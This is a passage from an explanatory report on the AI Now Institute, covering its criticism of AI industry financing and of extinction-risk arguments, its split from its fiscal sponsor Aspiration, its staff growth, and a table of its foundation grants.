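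In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West (2026) said that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. The companies had once paid for such projects from their revenues but were now borrowing. Some of the loans went to separate legal entities, so the debt did not appear on the companies' own balance sheets. Some of the lenders' money came from pension funds and life insurers, and she cited an estimate that a crash could destroy over $20 trillion in household wealth. She asked Congress to investigate the financing and stop "the bailout of the AI sector already underway".

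"Bailout" is a stretch, because West's examples, which include a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft and the use of federal land for data centres, are subsidies to an industry that was still expanding. Her account of the contracts is stronger, and it complicates the diagnosis of 2023. OpenAI had promised $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft, among others. It still needed the larger companies' machines, but they now needed its revenue as well, so the comparison to a barnacle no longer fits well. West also acknowledged that AI companies' revenues were growing quickly, but argued that they still sold their products below cost. A year earlier, *Artificial Power* had stated that no profitable uses existed or were "even on the horizon".

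### Extinction risk and company-led rules

AI Now has long been impatient with the fear that AI could cause human extinction. In its 2023 report, it complained that hype was drawing energy towards "far-off hypotheticals". *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of its *Artificial Power*, gives the full argument. The chapter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

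According to the chapter, warnings about extinction make flawed products look all-powerful, which helps sell them and attract investment. The warnings also encourage the US government to race China for a supposedly decisive technology. They narrow the policy debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower, leaving out who controls the technology and whom it already harms.

Later results have weakened the technical part of the chapter. It relied on scholars who argued that large models cannot create anything and only remix what people have made, and on a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. Since then, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. AI Now's political argument can hold without the technical one, but these results make it harder to dismiss powerful AI as a marketing story.

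Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, takes the extinction risk seriously and answered several such objections in a July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that society can address present harms and catastrophic risks together, and that both require public oversight of AI companies. He also thought that the companies' profit motive could conflict with public safety.

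AI Now's claim about who benefits does not settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from exaggerating a real risk. The two sides are also closer on policy than they sound. A rule requiring companies to demonstrate safety before release would suit someone who fears extinction at least as well as someone who worries about biased hiring software.

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when extinction scenarios were prominent in the news. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, called the threat "fear-mongering" and said she worried much more about unreliable AI in life-or-death settings, according to the AI Now Institute's press list. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at the institute, argued that the industry was calling for regulation in order to set its own standards. In an opinion article, Khlaaf compared AI with aviation and banking, which have independent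 oversight and meaningful penalties. She also said that "ordinary security engineering" would have prevented a hack involving OpenAI that reached data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She may well be right, but people who worry about losing control of AI could reply that this engineering was not in place when it was needed.

### Leaving the fiscal sponsor

AI Now remained a project of Aspiration for about three years after it left NYU. Its larger grants since 2023, as far as the funders have published them, are these:

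| Funder | Amount | Date | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $575,000 | February 2023–March 2025 | Aspiration | Harms of concentrated power |
| MacArthur Foundation | $300,000 | 2025, for one year | Aspiration | Flexible support for work on AI, national security and geopolitics |
| Ford Foundation | $367,500 | November 2025–October 2026 | AI Now Institute Inc | Harms of concentrated power |
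| MacArthur Foundation | $2 million | 2026 | AI Now Institute | Expansion of work on national security and AI |
| Humanity AI | $500,000 | 2026 | AI Now Institute | Accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government |

The first Ford grant was originally $300,000, and the foundation added $275,000 in February 2024. The MacArthur Foundation calls AI Now "a project of Aspiration" in the entry for 2025 on its *Aspiration* page.

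By then AI Now was setting up on its own. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognised the new organisation as a 501(c)(3) public charity in June 2025, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile in a commercial directory of non-profits. The directory is a secondary source, but it is supported by the Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, a grant that Ford approved in November 2025 and made directly to "AI Now Institute Inc".

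Ford's database also lists a $0 grant to Aspiration for the same work, approved in February 2025 and due to run until January 2027. The foundation probably planned to keep paying through the sponsor, then moved the money once AI Now could receive it.

The AI Now Institute's legal status changed before its daily operations did. In November 2025 its website still listed Aspiration as its fiscal sponsor. The institute's *AI Now Team Updates*, posted on 27 February 2026, introduced a board of directors made up of the journalist Karen Hao, the law professor Veena Dubal and Lucy Suchman, previously the institute's faculty adviser. Three months later its *Job Description Senior Operations Director* (2026) advertised for someone to oversee payroll, contracts and invoices, which a fiscal sponsor normally handles. The website now describes AI Now as a 501(c)(3) organisation.

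### More people, and a few large funders

AI Now was very small in 2023. The Landscape report credits five contributors, one of whom, Whittaker, worked at Signal. The Fox News article from later that year also suggests a team of about five at most. The institute listed 14 people in November 2025 and 21 in late 2026.

Most of the recent growth is in temporary or advisory roles. Twelve of the 21 people have fellow, adviser or in-residence titles, compared with seven of the 14 a year earlier. The number with ordinary staff titles rose only from seven to nine, although some fellows may work full time. The newer staff titles, including a second AI scientist and a communications associate, reflect more technical and organisational capacity.

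The funding is concentrated, with roughly three-fifths of the five grants' total of about $3.7 million coming from MacArthur. Humanity AI is a pooled fund whose ten founding partners include both Ford and MacArthur, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Other donors, such as the Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Network, have also supported AI Now, so it depends on Ford and MacArthur somewhat less than the grants in the table suggest.

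AI Now refuses corporate money, but this does not rule out money from fortunes made in technology, such as that of Pierre Omidyar, whose network is another founding partner of Humanity AI. The institute also states that its foundation funding "in general" supports its broad goals and "is not earmarked to specific projects". The newest grants fit that description only loosely. The MacArthur Foundation announced its $2 million specifically for work on national security, although that theme is much broader than a single project.

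AI Now's first listed paper on military AI came out in 2024, before MacArthur's grants for the subject, which suggests that the foundation was funding work the institute already wanted to do. But a funder can have influence without dictating findings, as Whittaker's essay argued about technology companies. If MacArthur lost interest in national security, AI Now would have to find other money for that work or do less of it.

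US tax law provides one limited check. To remain a public charity, an organisation normally has to receive at least a third of its support from the public, and under the usual test a private foundation's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total. A more lenient version of the test requires 10%, and new charities have five years before they must pass. Holdings shows no tax return for AI Now yet. Charities' published returns omit donors' names but show how much of the income came from large donors.
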